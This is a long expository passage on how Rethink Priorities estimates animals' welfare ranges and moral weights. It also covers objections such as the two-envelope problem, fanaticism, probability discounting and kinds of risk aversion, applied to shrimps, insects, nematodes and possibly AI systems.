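The project assumes hedonism, the view that only good and bad feelings make a life go better or worse, and unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. With both assumptions, the range can serve as a moral weight, which converts a benefit to an animal into an equivalent benefit to a human. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the estimates themselves describe only how well or badly an animal's life can go relative to a human's. If hedonism is true, that depends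 only on how intense the animal's feelings can be relative to ours.

Nobody can measure the intensity of feelings directly. *The Welfare Range Table* notes that even with people, researchers rely on behaviour, bodily changes and what people report, and most animals can't report what they feel. It therefore starts from theories of what feelings are for. Pain may signal to an animal that something is bad for it, let it compare options on a single scale, or help it learn what to avoid. An animal that does more of these things, or does them in more complex ways, may have a wider range of feeling.

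The team looked for about 90 traits connected with these functions. They include memory, self-control, boredom, mourning, oversensitivity after an injury and a response to painkillers. As with Duffy's probabilities of sentience, a program turned contractors' judgements about the traits into 10,000 simulations of each animal. The program assumed that humans have every trait. It then compared each animal with a human in nine ways:

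| Model | How it estimates the range |
|---|---|
| Qualitative | Divides the animal's total of traits by the human total |
| Qualitative, minus social | Does the same without traits of social behaviour |
| High-confidence | Uses only the traits the team was most confident about |
| Cubic | Cubes both totals before dividing |
| High-confidence cubic | Cubes the totals for the high-confidence traits |
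| Pleasure and pain | Emphasises emotions and responses to pain |
| Higher and lower pleasures | Compares cognitive traits with traits of feeling, after Mill's idea that some pleasures are higher |
| Undiluted experience | Reverses that comparison, so a simpler mind can have stronger feelings |
| Neuron count | Divides the animal's number of neurons by a human's |

The choice of model matters a lot. An animal with half the human total gets a range of 0.5 if the program divides the totals, and 0.125 if it cubes them first. For an animal with a tenth of the human total, the results are 0.1 and 0.001.

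The first adjustment accounts for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than we do. One possible clue is how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady to them. Rethink Priorities gives a 70% chance that such differences exist and matter morally, and a 40% chance that flicker tracks them, or 28% for both. On a simple weighted average, an animal that sees flicker at twice the human rate would have its range multiplied by 1.28. The second adjustment multiplies each range by the animal's probability of sentience. Duffy then combined the nine models, weighting them equally.

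### Pigs, shrimps and flies

The medians and ranges below are the ones Rethink Priorities published. The averages come from Duffy's account of the calculation, whose figures differ slightly.

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 | 0.48 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.33 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.35 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.15 |
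| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | 0.14 |
| Shrimps | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.19 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 | 0.09 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 0.04 |

These figures are already adjusted for the probability of sentience, so multiplying the 0.031 for shrimp by the probability that shrimp are sentient counts that probability twice. *Moral Weight Explainer* makes this mistake easy because it presents the adjusted figures as though they showed how much each animal can feel.

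In Rethink Priorities' simulations of how strongly different animals can feel, shrimps rank below bees and salmon by median but above both by average. A minority of the simulations gave shrimps very strong feelings, in some cases stronger than a human's, which raises the average but has little effect on the median. Rethink Priorities reports medians because outliers affect them less. But the expected value rule uses averages, and for shrimps the average is about six times the median.

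For the charity choosing between 1,000 pigs and 200,000 shrimps, the shrimps come first whether it uses the medians or the averages. If each project improves every animal's life by the same share of its welfare range, the pigs get 515 points and the shrimps 6,200 using the medians, and about 480 and 38,000 using the averages.

Fischer and his team call the figures placeholders, and their own views are less precise. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they have a credence of 0.65 that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates they studied are within a factor of 10 of each other. They have a credence of 0.6 that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of 100 of the nonhuman vertebrates' ranges.

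The 2024 book kept the basic method, and Fischer still defends its main claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. *Moral Weight Explainer* reports that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, now combines the estimates with those of its own staff when it compares projects. Rethink Priorities uses simplified animal weights in a tool for donors. Its chief executive, Davis, says the weights may need recalibrating if users find them too simple.

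Applying the figures to crabs exposes a weakness in the conversion to healthy years. Suppose that boiling puts a crab at the bottom of its welfare range for three minutes, and that a health service would pay £30,000 for a year of healthy human life. If a human's worst state is only as bad as good health is good, three minutes of it cancel out three minutes of good health, worth about 17p. The crab's three minutes count for 0.023 as much, or less than half a penny, compared with the 70p it costs to stun the crab.

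But almost anyone would pay more than 17p to avoid being boiled for three minutes. The symmetry assumption greatly undervalues the avoidance of agony, for people as well as crabs. If boiling were as bad for a person as losing three days of healthy life, and crabs' welfare were skewed towards the negative in the same way, sparing a crab would be worth about £5.70. Both calculations use the same welfare range for crabs relative to humans.

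### Whether clever animals feel more

Rethink Priorities' list of traits includes memory and parental care, which have no obvious connection to how much boiling water hurts an animal. It includes each trait because some version of hedonism or some theory of feelings makes that trait relevant. It would drop the irrelevant traits if it could check its estimates against known welfare ranges, but none are known. *Moral Weight Explainer* adds that the project typically assumes only a weak connection between a trait and the welfare range.

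This reply fits poorly with another of the project's arguments. Rethink Priorities doubts that humans' most impressive abilities make their feelings much more intense. It thinks these abilities mostly give people a greater variety of feelings, which probably doesn't matter if hedonism is true. If so, a pig shouldn't get a lower score for lacking them, and several of the models score animals too low. A simpler mind could even make some pain worse. A person with toothache can look forward to seeing the dentist, while a pig with toothache may have nothing in mind except the pain. Only the undiluted experience model allows much for that possibility, and it has a ninth of the weight.

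Another objection is that the estimates are too high because the researchers found so few traits that animals definitely lack. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify reducing the estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. Even the smaller reduction is debatable, since the program already treats every unstudied trait as absent.

The scoring is also crude. For example, the project records only whether an animal is capable of reversal learning, which means stopping something that used to bring a reward and switching to something else. Some animals learn to do this much faster than others, but the scoring ignores the difference. Rethink Priorities says its results could change significantly if researchers discovered ten levels of the skill and shrimps reached only the second.

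Bees score higher than salmon, which the team itself finds implausible. The team let the result stand because the two ranges overlap a great deal, people may be biased towards vertebrates, and it had no principled way to adjust the scores. That seems the right policy. If the team had corrected each result that looked odd, the table would record the team's intuitions, which would add little for readers who have their own.

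### Neuron counts

Counting neurons seems to avoid much of this guesswork, since a neuron count is a number that scientists can measure. It also fits the common view that bigger brains feel more. The results are very different from the project's overall estimates:

| Animal | Neurons relative to a human | Median estimate from all nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 |
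| Shrimps | 0.000001 | 0.031 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.000004 | 0.013 |

On neuron counts alone, it would take about 187 pigs to match one human, and a million shrimps.

An animal's neuron count doesn't show what those neurons do. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which normal cognition doesn't require. If the cerebellum also contributes little to feeling, a person's total neuron count is a poor measure of how much they can feel. We also don't know that the intensity of feeling rises in proportion to the count. Twice as many neurons might double the strength of a pain, or might only let the animal locate the pain more precisely.

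According to Rethink Priorities, some ways of including neuron counts would also raise the estimates for invertebrates, though it doesn't regard the count as a good measure. It gives neuron counts a weight of one ninth, which it describes as a compromise with people who trust them more. It also considered the idea that a large brain contains many conscious systems, whose number grows with its neurons, but left this out as too controversial.

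The compromise of including neuron counts affects the low end of the estimates much more than the middle. For pigs, it lowers the 5th percentile from about 0.2 to 0.005, but the median only from 0.565 to 0.512. The 0.005 figure is therefore the result of a single model and doesn't show that most of the models give much weight to so low a value.

### Whether feelings can be compared at all

Browning thinks scientists can measure the welfare of one animal on its own scale. They can find out what a hen looks like at her best and at her worst, and where she is between the two. But they lack a formula for converting one animal's scale into another's, like the one for converting inches into centimetres.

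Suppose a fright doubles a sheep's heart rate but raises a goat's by only half. The sheep may have been more frightened, or both may have felt the same fear and the sheep's heart reacted more strongly. Both explanations fit the data, and more measurements of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Similarly, prey animals tend to stay quiet when in pain because a cry would show predators that they are weak, so someone who judged pain by noise would underestimate theirs.

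People get around this by assuming either that sheep and goats can feel equally strongly, so the difference in heart rate reflects how their bodies express fear, or that their bodies express fear in the same way, so the difference reflects how frightened they were. Browning thinks either assumption can be reasonable for animals with similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. The brain structures that produce emotion seem to have a common origin in all mammals, so there is some basis for comparing a pig with a person, but much less for comparing a shrimp with a person.

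The Moral Weight Project relies on its own assumption that a trait such as self-control adds about as much to intensity in a shrimp as in a human. Repeating the simulation 10,000 times doesn't test this assumption, because every run includes it. The width of the published ranges reflects uncertainty about which traits an animal has and how to combine them, but Duffy warns that it leaves out uncertainty about the method as a whole.

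The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues instead that all welfare ranges are the same, a view that a chapter of *Weighing Animal Welfare* responds to. If she is right, a shrimp's weight is just its probability of sentience, which Duffy puts at about 0.43 on average, more than double the project's average for shrimps. Giving up on measuring differences therefore still leaves us comparing animals, and here it would favour the smallest ones. Birch's proportionality tests avoid a common unit but face a similar difficulty when a panel has to choose between crabs and people.

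Comparisons with machines would be even harder. Browning's two grounds for assuming similarity would help little, since a computer shares neither our anatomy nor our evolutionary history. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, call comparisons between beings made of different materials important, difficult and potentially tractable.

Multiplying a probability by a range also assumes that whether a being feels and how much it feels are separate questions. Tomasik (2014) rejects this in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* He thinks sentience comes in degrees, with no single step at which it begins. He describes a robot he considers marginally sentient, which monitors light, temperature and its own energy level, and broadcasts to the rest of its program whichever reading is furthest from normal.

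Tomasik might say that the robot certainly has a thousandth of a human's sentience, while someone else might give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of having as much as a human. The expected value rule treats these views alike, because both give the robot a weight of 0.001. A probability threshold of 0.05 does not, because the robot certainly feels something on the first view and almost certainly feels nothing on the second, so it passes only on the first. Anyone who sets a threshold must therefore say whether a very small degree of sentience is enough to count.

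### If feelings aren't all that matters

Many people think that friendship, knowledge and achievement make a life better even when they bring no pleasure. Fischer notes that knowledge can be depressing and love taxing, so on this view their value can't always come from how they feel. If humans can have many of these goods and shrimps can't, an estimate based on hedonism overstates the shrimp's welfare range relative to ours.

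Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might reduce its estimates for animals by about two thirds, but not much more, because it argues that pleasure and pain remain very important on most other theories of welfare. The estimate for pigs would fall from 0.515 to about 0.17, with chickens at 0.11 and shrimps at 0.01. If each project affects the same share of the animal's range, the shrimp project would still score higher than the pig project, since both scores would fall by the same proportion.

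The limit of two thirds depends on how much of human welfare comes from goods other than feelings, such as friendship and knowledge. If feelings account for a third of the human range and animals have no other goods, dividing by three is right. If feelings account for only a twentieth, the right divisor is twenty, which leaves pigs at about 0.026. Such a small share is hard to defend for severe pain, which can make those other goods almost worthless to the person suffering it. It is easier to defend for the positive half of the range, so the correction should probably be smaller for projects that prevent agony than for projects that make contented animals happier.

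People who reject unitarianism think the same amount of welfare matters more in some individuals than in others. They may discount animal welfare as heavily as they like, so rejecting unitarianism could change the figures by any amount. Rethink Priorities replies that this view is very hard to defend, and that even people who hold it can start from the estimates and apply their own discount.

### The two-envelope problem

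Suppose researchers agreed on everything except one question. They think that a sentient shrimp's pain is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 times as bad as a human's. The average seems easy to work out, but it depends on whose pain serves as the unit:

| Unit | If a shrimp feels 0.01 as much | If a shrimp feels as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human's pain is 1 | A shrimp's is 0.01 | A shrimp's is 1 | A shrimp's is 0.505 |
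| A shrimp's pain is 1 | A human's is 100 | A human's is 1 | A human's is 50.5 |

In the top row, two shrimps matter slightly more than one human. In the bottom row, a human is worth 50.5 shrimps, so a shrimp is worth about 0.02 of a human. If a charity could spare either one person or ten shrimps, it should choose the shrimps under the first calculation and the person under the second, although both use the same evidence.

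The name comes from a puzzle in which a similar mistake about averages makes it seem that someone holding one of two envelopes should always swap it for the other. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a version with two elephants and one human. If all animals count equally, helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human. If brain size matters, helping the human is twice as good. Someone who gives these views even odds and plans to help the elephants calculates that helping the human is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × 2, or 1.25 times as much, and switches. They then repeat the calculation with helping the human as the baseline, find that helping the elephants is worth 1.25 times as much, and switch back.

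The trouble is that each row of the table holds a different thing fixed. The top row assumes that human pain is equally bad in both cases, and that only the shrimp's pain varies. The bottom row assumes the reverse. Let *h*₁ be how bad the human's pain is if shrimps feel little, and *h*₂ how bad it is if they feel as much as we do. The shrimp's weight is its expected pain divided by the human's:

> Weight = (0.5 × 0.01 × *h*₁ + 0.5 × *h*₂) ÷ (0.5 × *h*₁ + 0.5 × *h*₂)

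This comes to 0.505 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, 0.1 if *h*₁ is 10 times *h*₂, and 0.02 if *h*₁ is 100 times *h*₂. So the charity can't find the answer from the ratios alone, and has to decide whether learning more about shrimps should change its view of how bad human pain is.

In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Shiller (2024) considers whether this affects Rethink Priorities' estimates, which all use the human as the unit. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of unit could matter. It assumes that the eight trait-based models all give their average for pigs, 0.548, and that neuron counts get a ninth of the weight. With the human as the unit, a pig is worth about 0.49, and neuron counts barely affect the result. With the pig as the unit, a human is worth 1.8 pigs on the eight trait-based models and 187 on the neuron-count model. The weighted average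 is about 22 pigs, mostly because of neuron counts, so a pig is worth only about 0.045 of a human.

The leading proposal is to keep human welfare as the unit of comparison. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, by Michael St. Jules, argues that we understand welfare through our own experience, which we value directly. Discoveries about shrimps don't change how much a stubbed toe hurts a person. We don't know how a shrimp's pain compares with that, so the value assigned to the shrimp's pain should vary. *Welfare and moral weights*, which summarises this and related arguments, says that the approach would raise the priority of nonhumans.

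Doubt about sentience is another reason not to use shrimps as the unit. If shrimps might feel nothing, a human's pain might be infinitely many times as bad as a shrimp's. The human's average weight is then infinite, however small the chance that shrimps feel nothing. In human units, the shrimp's weight is zero in that case, which only lowers its average.

A shrimp able to reason could use the same argument to make its own pain the unit, and it would reach the opposite conclusion. Someone might object to the argument on these grounds, but the shrimp would have different evidence, because it would know its own pain directly and have to guess at ours. Two people in different towns can likewise make different forecasts from different evidence without either reasoning badly.

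The proposal works best when the doubt is about facts, such as how strongly a shrimp feels, but the doubt in the elephant case is about values. A person who wonders whether brain size matters morally may also be unsure how much a human's pain matters, and can't settle that by attending to the pain. Holding the human fixed then assumes that human pain matters equally on both moral views, which someone who holds one of them may deny.

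Another approach is to use an average that doesn't depend on the unit, such as the geometric mean. The geometric mean of 0.01 and 1 is the square root of their product, 0.1. With the shrimp as the unit, the geometric mean of 100 and 1 is 10, which again makes a shrimp worth 0.1. But the geometric mean isn't an expected value, and any chance that shrimps feel nothing makes it zero.

*Multiplier arguments are often flawed* uses the problem against a common argument for helping animals, which says that even a modest chance that they matter a great deal makes them the better cause. It doesn't claim that the problem defeats the case for animals by itself. It recommends writing out the results under each credible theory before averaging them. In the charity's choice, helping the person is ten times as good if shrimps feel little, and helping the ten shrimps is ten times as good if they feel as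 much as we do. The evidence is evenly balanced between these, so averaging favours the shrimps only for someone who thinks a human's pain is about equally bad in both cases. The critic agrees that people who hold this view can accept the argument's conclusion, but says that many people don't hold it.

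## Small probabilities, large numbers and attitudes to risk

A donor might refuse to follow expected value even if they knew exactly how a shrimp's pain compares with a person's. Under expected value, a large enough population of tiny animals outweighs any given number of people, however little each animal counts and even when the animals almost certainly feel nothing.

### Insects, microbes and AI systems

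The philosopher Derek Parfit posed a puzzle about total happiness. A population of two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seems better than one of a million people with a million units each, because it has almost twice as much pleasure and its members are nearly as happy. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each would be better still, and after enough steps the best population is a vast one whose members are barely happy, with a single unit each. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) replaces the vast human population with insects. If enough ants would feel more pleasure in total than a small human population, classical utilitarianism implies that we should bring about the ant population, all else equal.

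That conclusion doesn't depend on any doubt about whether ants can feel. Sebo adds that doubt in a case he calls Pascal's bugging, modeled on the puzzle of Pascal's mugging. In the puzzle, a mugger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. You should refuse if you think he is less than 50% likely to pay. He then promises larger and larger sums. If the sums grow faster than your trust shrinks, handing over the money eventually has a higher expected value than refusing.

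In Pascal's bugging, the enormous number is of microbes. Suppose each has a one in a trillion chance of being sentient, and could feel a billionth as much as a person if it were. A septillion microbes (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) would then carry as much expected weight as 1,000 people. If the chance were a thousand times smaller, a thousand times as many microbes would make up for it. Sebo compares this with betting on a tiny chance of creating a vast number of happy people in the far future. The arithmetic is the same, but the tiny chance is that existing microbes are sentient rather than that sentient people will exist.

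AI systems could exist in even larger numbers. Sebo imagines that if humanity expands beyond Earth, it might build solar-powered networks of artificial minds, because it could make far more of these than of biological ones. They might be less likely than animals to be sentient, but their numbers could more than compensate. His nearer-term example is climate change. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so the world might end up with more insects and fewer large animals. If the insects have more expected welfare in total than the large animals, whether climate change is good or bad in the short term depends mainly on whether insects' lives contain more pleasure than pain.

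Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why it wouldn't be proportionate to raze London, given how many insects and other animals die there every year. They are sure that no ordinary citizens' panel would agree to it, but they don't think that answers the question. One of them is tempted to think that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather revise any principle that denies them that priority.

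Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept these conclusions in theory but may avoid some of them in practice, because we know much less about how to help insects than about how to help people, and because the far future may depend on humanity surviving. He admits that the appeal to the far future replaces one surprising conclusion with another. The appeal to ignorance would let us leave microbes out of the calculation only if we had no idea at all how to help them. If we have even a very slight idea, the expected benefit is smaller but not zero, and a larger number of microbes could make up for that too.

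### Fanaticism

In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) calls a decision rule fanatical if it would always give up a sure good for a chance of a sufficiently greater one, no matter how small the chance. Expected value is fanatical unless there is a limit to how much value an outcome can have. Barrett finds fanaticism extremely counterintuitive and thinks common sense requires a more moderate view.

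Most practical disputes about sentience don't involve such small chances. Clatterbuck notes that the probabilities for shrimps and insects are closer to 0.1 than to one in a billion. A policy of not acting on one-in-a-billion chances is therefore a reason to ignore microbes but not shrimps.

The main argument for accepting fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Suppose one project is certain to spare 1,000 animals from pain, and a second has a 99% chance of sparing 10,000 animals and otherwise achieves nothing. Most people would prefer the second. Each further step multiplies the number of animals by ten and the chance of success by 0.99. After 1,375 steps, the chance is below one in a million. If each project is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last project is better than the first.

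Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to accept something unpalatable here:

- A reckless theory gives up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A timid theory permits people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

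This is a problem for moderates but doesn't refute them, because they can choose timidity. Refusing to help ten times as many animals seems foolish when the chance of success would fall only from 100% to 99%, and less foolish when it would fall from 0.00000101 to 0.000001. But a moderate has to start refusing somewhere, and the chances on either side of that point will be almost identical.

Sebo also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism because self-interest, speciesism and our poor grasp of large numbers would make us find these conclusions absurd even if they were correct. That is a good reason not to reject the conclusions just because they seem absurd. But it isn't evidence that they are correct, and someone could use the same argument to defend almost any strange claim about which beings matter.

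### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Another response is to leave very small probabilities out of practical decisions altogether. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* calls this "probability discounting" and traces the idea to cases like Pascal's mugging. Applied to sentience, with *ε* as the cut-off, the rule is:

> If *p* < *ε*, the being's interests get no weight. If *p* ≥ *ε*, they get the weight *p* × *s*.

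This adds a threshold to expected value. Unlike an ordinary threshold rule, it still weights a being above the cut-off in proportion to *p* and to what is at stake. With *ε* at 1 in 1,000, a nematode with a 5 in 1,000 chance of sentience would get a small weight, and a microbe with a one in a trillion chance would get none.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes a defence of ignoring low objective chances, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, from a defence of ignoring low credences. Only the second applies to sentience, because nematodes either feel something or don't, and the 0.005 reflects our ignorance. A biologist who puts the probability of microbe sentience at one in a trillion probably has no evidence that would distinguish this from one in a quadrillion. An expected value calculation would multiply her guess by a septillion, and the result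 would outweigh everything she knows about people. That seems a good reason to ignore the guess, but the same ignorance makes it hard for her to show that the right figure is below the cut-off.

Cut-offs also work badly for possibilities that are each unlikely but likely together. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022), which aims to amend the proposal rather than reject it, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large maximum. If the maximum is 1,998, there are 2,000 equally likely results. You can lose at most a dollar, and you win almost $1,000 on average. But each result has a 1 in 2,000 chance, so a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 removes them all and leaves no reason to play.

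The same thing can happen with theories of sentience. Suppose someone's credence of 0.005 in nematode sentience is spread evenly over ten theories. Each theory contributes 0.0005, which is below the cut-off, so they will ignore nematodes if they discount theories one at a time, but not if they add up the contributions first. Adding them up first is clearly better, but the example shows that a cut-off needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities.

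Ignoring small probabilities causes a similar problem when actions are repeated. In "Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 would ignore this one every time, but if he crossed one road a day this way for 80 years, he would have about a 1 in 5 chance of serious injury. A fishing company could exploit a cut-off in the same way by dividing a harmful plan into many small steps, each with a chance of hurting a sentient animal that falls below the cut-off.

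Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a possibility also distorts every other decision that depends on it. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.0005 that nematodes are sentient and rounds it down to zero. A friend offers her a 1p bet that pays £1 million if scientists ever establish that nematodes are sentient. If she is sure that scientists will establish the truth, the bet is worth about £500 at her original credence, but rounding down to zero means she has to refuse it.

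A person can ignore microbes without betting badly or walking into traffic if she applies a cut-off only to moral weight, adds up the chances from all the theories first, and considers whole policies instead of single acts. But Beckstead and Thomas's result still applies to her, because a kind of animal whose chance of being sentient falls from just above the cut-off to just below it loses all its weight at once, however many of them there are.

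### A billion nematodes and one uncertainty

Nematodes of one species have nearly identical nervous systems, so whatever makes one of them sentient, or prevents it from being so, probably does the same for the others. If the probability that a given worm is sentient is 0.005, then there is roughly a 0.995 chance that none of a billion worms feels anything, and a 0.005 chance that almost all of them do. If each worm's chance were instead independent of the others', about 5 million of them would almost certainly be sentient.

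Expected value is the same whether the worms' chances of sentience are separate or shared, because the average number of sentient worms is 5 million either way. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who cares about the chance of achieving nothing. Helping the worms would almost certainly do some good if their chances were separate, but almost certainly none if they shared a single chance, even with another billion worms.

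Unresponsive patients differ from the worms because their brain injuries vary. If a million such patients each had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of being conscious, about 100 of them would be conscious, yet a hospital that applied a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 to each patient would ignore them all. The cut-off should therefore apply to the chance that a policy affects anyone who is sentient, which is nearly 1 for the patients and 0.005 for the worms. Copies of one AI model are more like the worms because they run the same software, so a company with a million copies mostly faces one uncertainty about whether that model is sentient.

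Donors can reduce the risk of achieving nothing by helping several kinds of animal, but only if some kinds could be sentient when others are not. Clatterbuck imagines a donor named Shane who gives shrimps a 0.1 chance of being sentient and so hesitates to help them. He might divide his money among shrimps, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms, each with a 0.1 chance of being sentient. She puts the probability that at least one gift makes a difference at 0.5, the sum of the five chances. If the chances are independent, the correct figure is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

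But the chances that different invertebrates are sentient may not be independent. Clatterbuck points out that if sentience rarely evolves and passes down through lineages, then probably either all invertebrates are sentient or none is, and the chance that any of Shane's five gifts helps a sentient animal stays close to 0.1. The chances also depend on the same theories of sentience, since all five gifts fail if only vertebrates can feel.

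### Three kinds of risk aversion

Someone who dislikes risk might refuse to help shrimps because the money would probably be wasted. Someone else who dislikes risk might insist on helping them in case they are suffering in enormous numbers. Before she and Fischer published *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024) in the journal *Ethics*, Clatterbuck separated three attitudes that people call risk aversion:

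- Aversion to bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst ways that things could turn out.
- Aversion to making no difference gives extra weight to the chance that an action achieves nothing or does harm.
- Aversion to ambiguity counts against relying on probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

To model aversion to bad outcomes, she uses a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. For a choice with two possible results, it is:

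> Risk-weighted value = worse result + *r*(*q*) × (better result − worse result)

Here *q* is the probability of the better result, and *r* is a function that describes how much the person dislikes risk. If *r*(*q*) = *q*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. Buchak's working example, *r*(*q*) = *q*², gives the better result less weight. Suppose a coin toss pays $200 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Its expected value is $50, so a person who maximises expected value plays. With *r*(*q*) = *q*², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so a person with that attitude to risk refuses.

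Suppose a possible harm to an animal has a 1% chance of being real and would amount to 10,000 units if it were. Preventing it would mean a loss of 150 units whether or not the harm is real.

By expected value, doing nothing loses 1% of 10,000, or 100, which is less than the cost of 150. The rule favours doing nothing.

A person who is averse to bad outcomes squares the 0.99 chance of no harm, which gives 0.9801. For her, doing nothing is worth −10,000 + 0.9801 × 10,000, or −199. Paying is worth −150 because its cost is certain, so she pays.

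A person who is averse to making no difference applies the same formula to what the payment changes. Paying makes things worse by 150 if the harm is unreal and better by 9,850 if it is real. The better result has a probability of 0.01, which squares to 0.0001, so paying is worth −150 + 0.0001 × 10,000, or −149. Doing nothing changes nothing and is worth 0, so he doesn't pay.

| Attitude | Do nothing | Pay 150 | Choice |
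|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −100 | −150 | Do nothing |
| Averse to bad outcomes | −199 | −150 | Pay |
| Averse to making no difference | 0 | −149 | Do nothing |

The two risk-averse people agree about the probability, the harm, the cost and even the function *r*. They differ only in whether they worry about how the world turns out or about what their own action changes.

### Shrimps, people and chickens

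Clatterbuck applies these attitudes to her three imagined projects. The table shows how much better each project is than doing nothing if shrimps have a 0.1 chance of being sentient and chickens have a 0.9 chance.

| Project | Expected value | Averse to bad outcomes | Averse to making no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help 100 million shrimps | 100,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Help 1,000 people | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
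| Help a million chickens | 1,800,000 | 1,820,000 | 1,620,000 |

(Clatterbuck prints 810,000 for chickens in the last column, and a slightly different value for doing nothing, but her method gives these figures.)

Aversion to bad outcomes nearly doubles the advantage of helping shrimps, because it gives almost twice the normal weight to the worst case, in which they are sentient and suffering in vast numbers. Aversion to making no difference puts people ahead of shrimps, because the shrimp project has a 90% chance of being useless. Chickens come first in every column. For the charity choosing between pigs, shrimps and nematodes, aversion to making no difference would move nematodes from first place to last. Their score would fall from 5,000 to 25, while pigs and shrimps would each score about 960.

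Someone who rejects unitarianism could also rank people above shrimps, in this example by giving human welfare more than 2.5 times the weight of shrimp welfare. Clatterbuck considers such weights arbitrary. Aversion to making no difference gives a similar ranking without them, and that ranking can change with the evidence, since shrimps rank above people once their probability of sentience exceeds 0.2. Rethink Priorities' average estimate is about 0.43, which would make the shrimp project worth about 185,000. This aversion therefore favours people over shrimps only for someone who thinks shrimps are much less likely to be sentient than Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck's own organisation, does.

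These attitudes also lead to different priorities among wild animals. According to Rethink Priorities, people averse to bad outcomes would favour the most abundant groups, while people averse to making no difference would favour those most likely to be sentient. It suggests looking for projects that reduce suffering without changing the number or kinds of animals in an ecosystem, because such projects are more likely to look good whatever people's attitude to risk.

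### Is it reasonable to care about making a difference?

Clatterbuck describes Jane, a philanthropist who diverts millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to improving conditions at insect farms. Jane thinks there is a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but expected value favours them because there are so many. It's natural to object that there is a 99% chance the money is wasted.

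Critics reply that this objection is about Jane, not the world. A person who wants to be sure she made a difference may find more meaning in her own life, but someone who cares only about how well things go shouldn't mind whether the good came from her.

Suppose there is an even chance that crabs are sentient. If a donor does nothing, total welfare will be 0 if they are sentient and 10 if they aren't. She can help either people or crabs:

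| | If crabs are sentient | If crabs are not sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Help people, adding 10 either way | 10 | 20 |
| Help crabs, adding 21 only if they are sentient | 21 | 10 |

Helping people leaves an even chance that total welfare will be 10 or 20. Helping crabs leaves an even chance of 10 or 21, which is slightly better for anyone who cares about total welfare, whatever their attitude to bad outcomes. But a donor who is averse to making no difference values helping people at 10 and helping crabs at 0.25 × 21, or 5.25. She helps people, although it is the worse gamble, because she wants to be sure of changing something.

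Clatterbuck defends the attitude by asking us to picture 1,000 possible futures. An expected value maximiser is content to improve only one of them, if it becomes good enough. Clatterbuck thinks it can also matter how many futures turn out better than they would have been, and that a person could care about this even when somebody else is acting. This explains why many of us object to Jane's choice, but not why the donor in the crab example should prefer a gamble that is worse overall. Anyone who adopts the attitude therefore has to accept choices like the donor's.

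### When nobody knows the probability

Matt has watched a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, while Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both assign heads a probability of 0.5, so a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails has an expected value of $2.50 for each of them. Clatterbuck notes that Pat might still prefer a certain $1 to the bet, because her 0.5 expresses pure ignorance.

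The probability that a shrimp is sentient resembles Pat's coin more than Matt's. Clatterbuck concludes that people who are averse to ambiguity should either help animals whose sentience is better established or fund research on those whose sentience is less so. She cites Holden Karnofsky's argument that expected value can favor options we know little about. A vague estimate often includes a chance of an enormous benefit merely because nobody has ruled it out, so a charity might look worse after careful research than before it. She also uses rocks as a test case, because there are a great many of them and panpsychists think all matter is conscious to some degree. If we ignore rocks because we have much better reasons for taking shrimps seriously, we are probably already somewhat averse to ambiguity.

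Yet the same attitude can support protecting animals we know little about. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* presents ambiguity aversion as one possible basis for the precautionary principle. On that view, a person who can't assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. But a probability can be unfavourable to one option and favourable to another.

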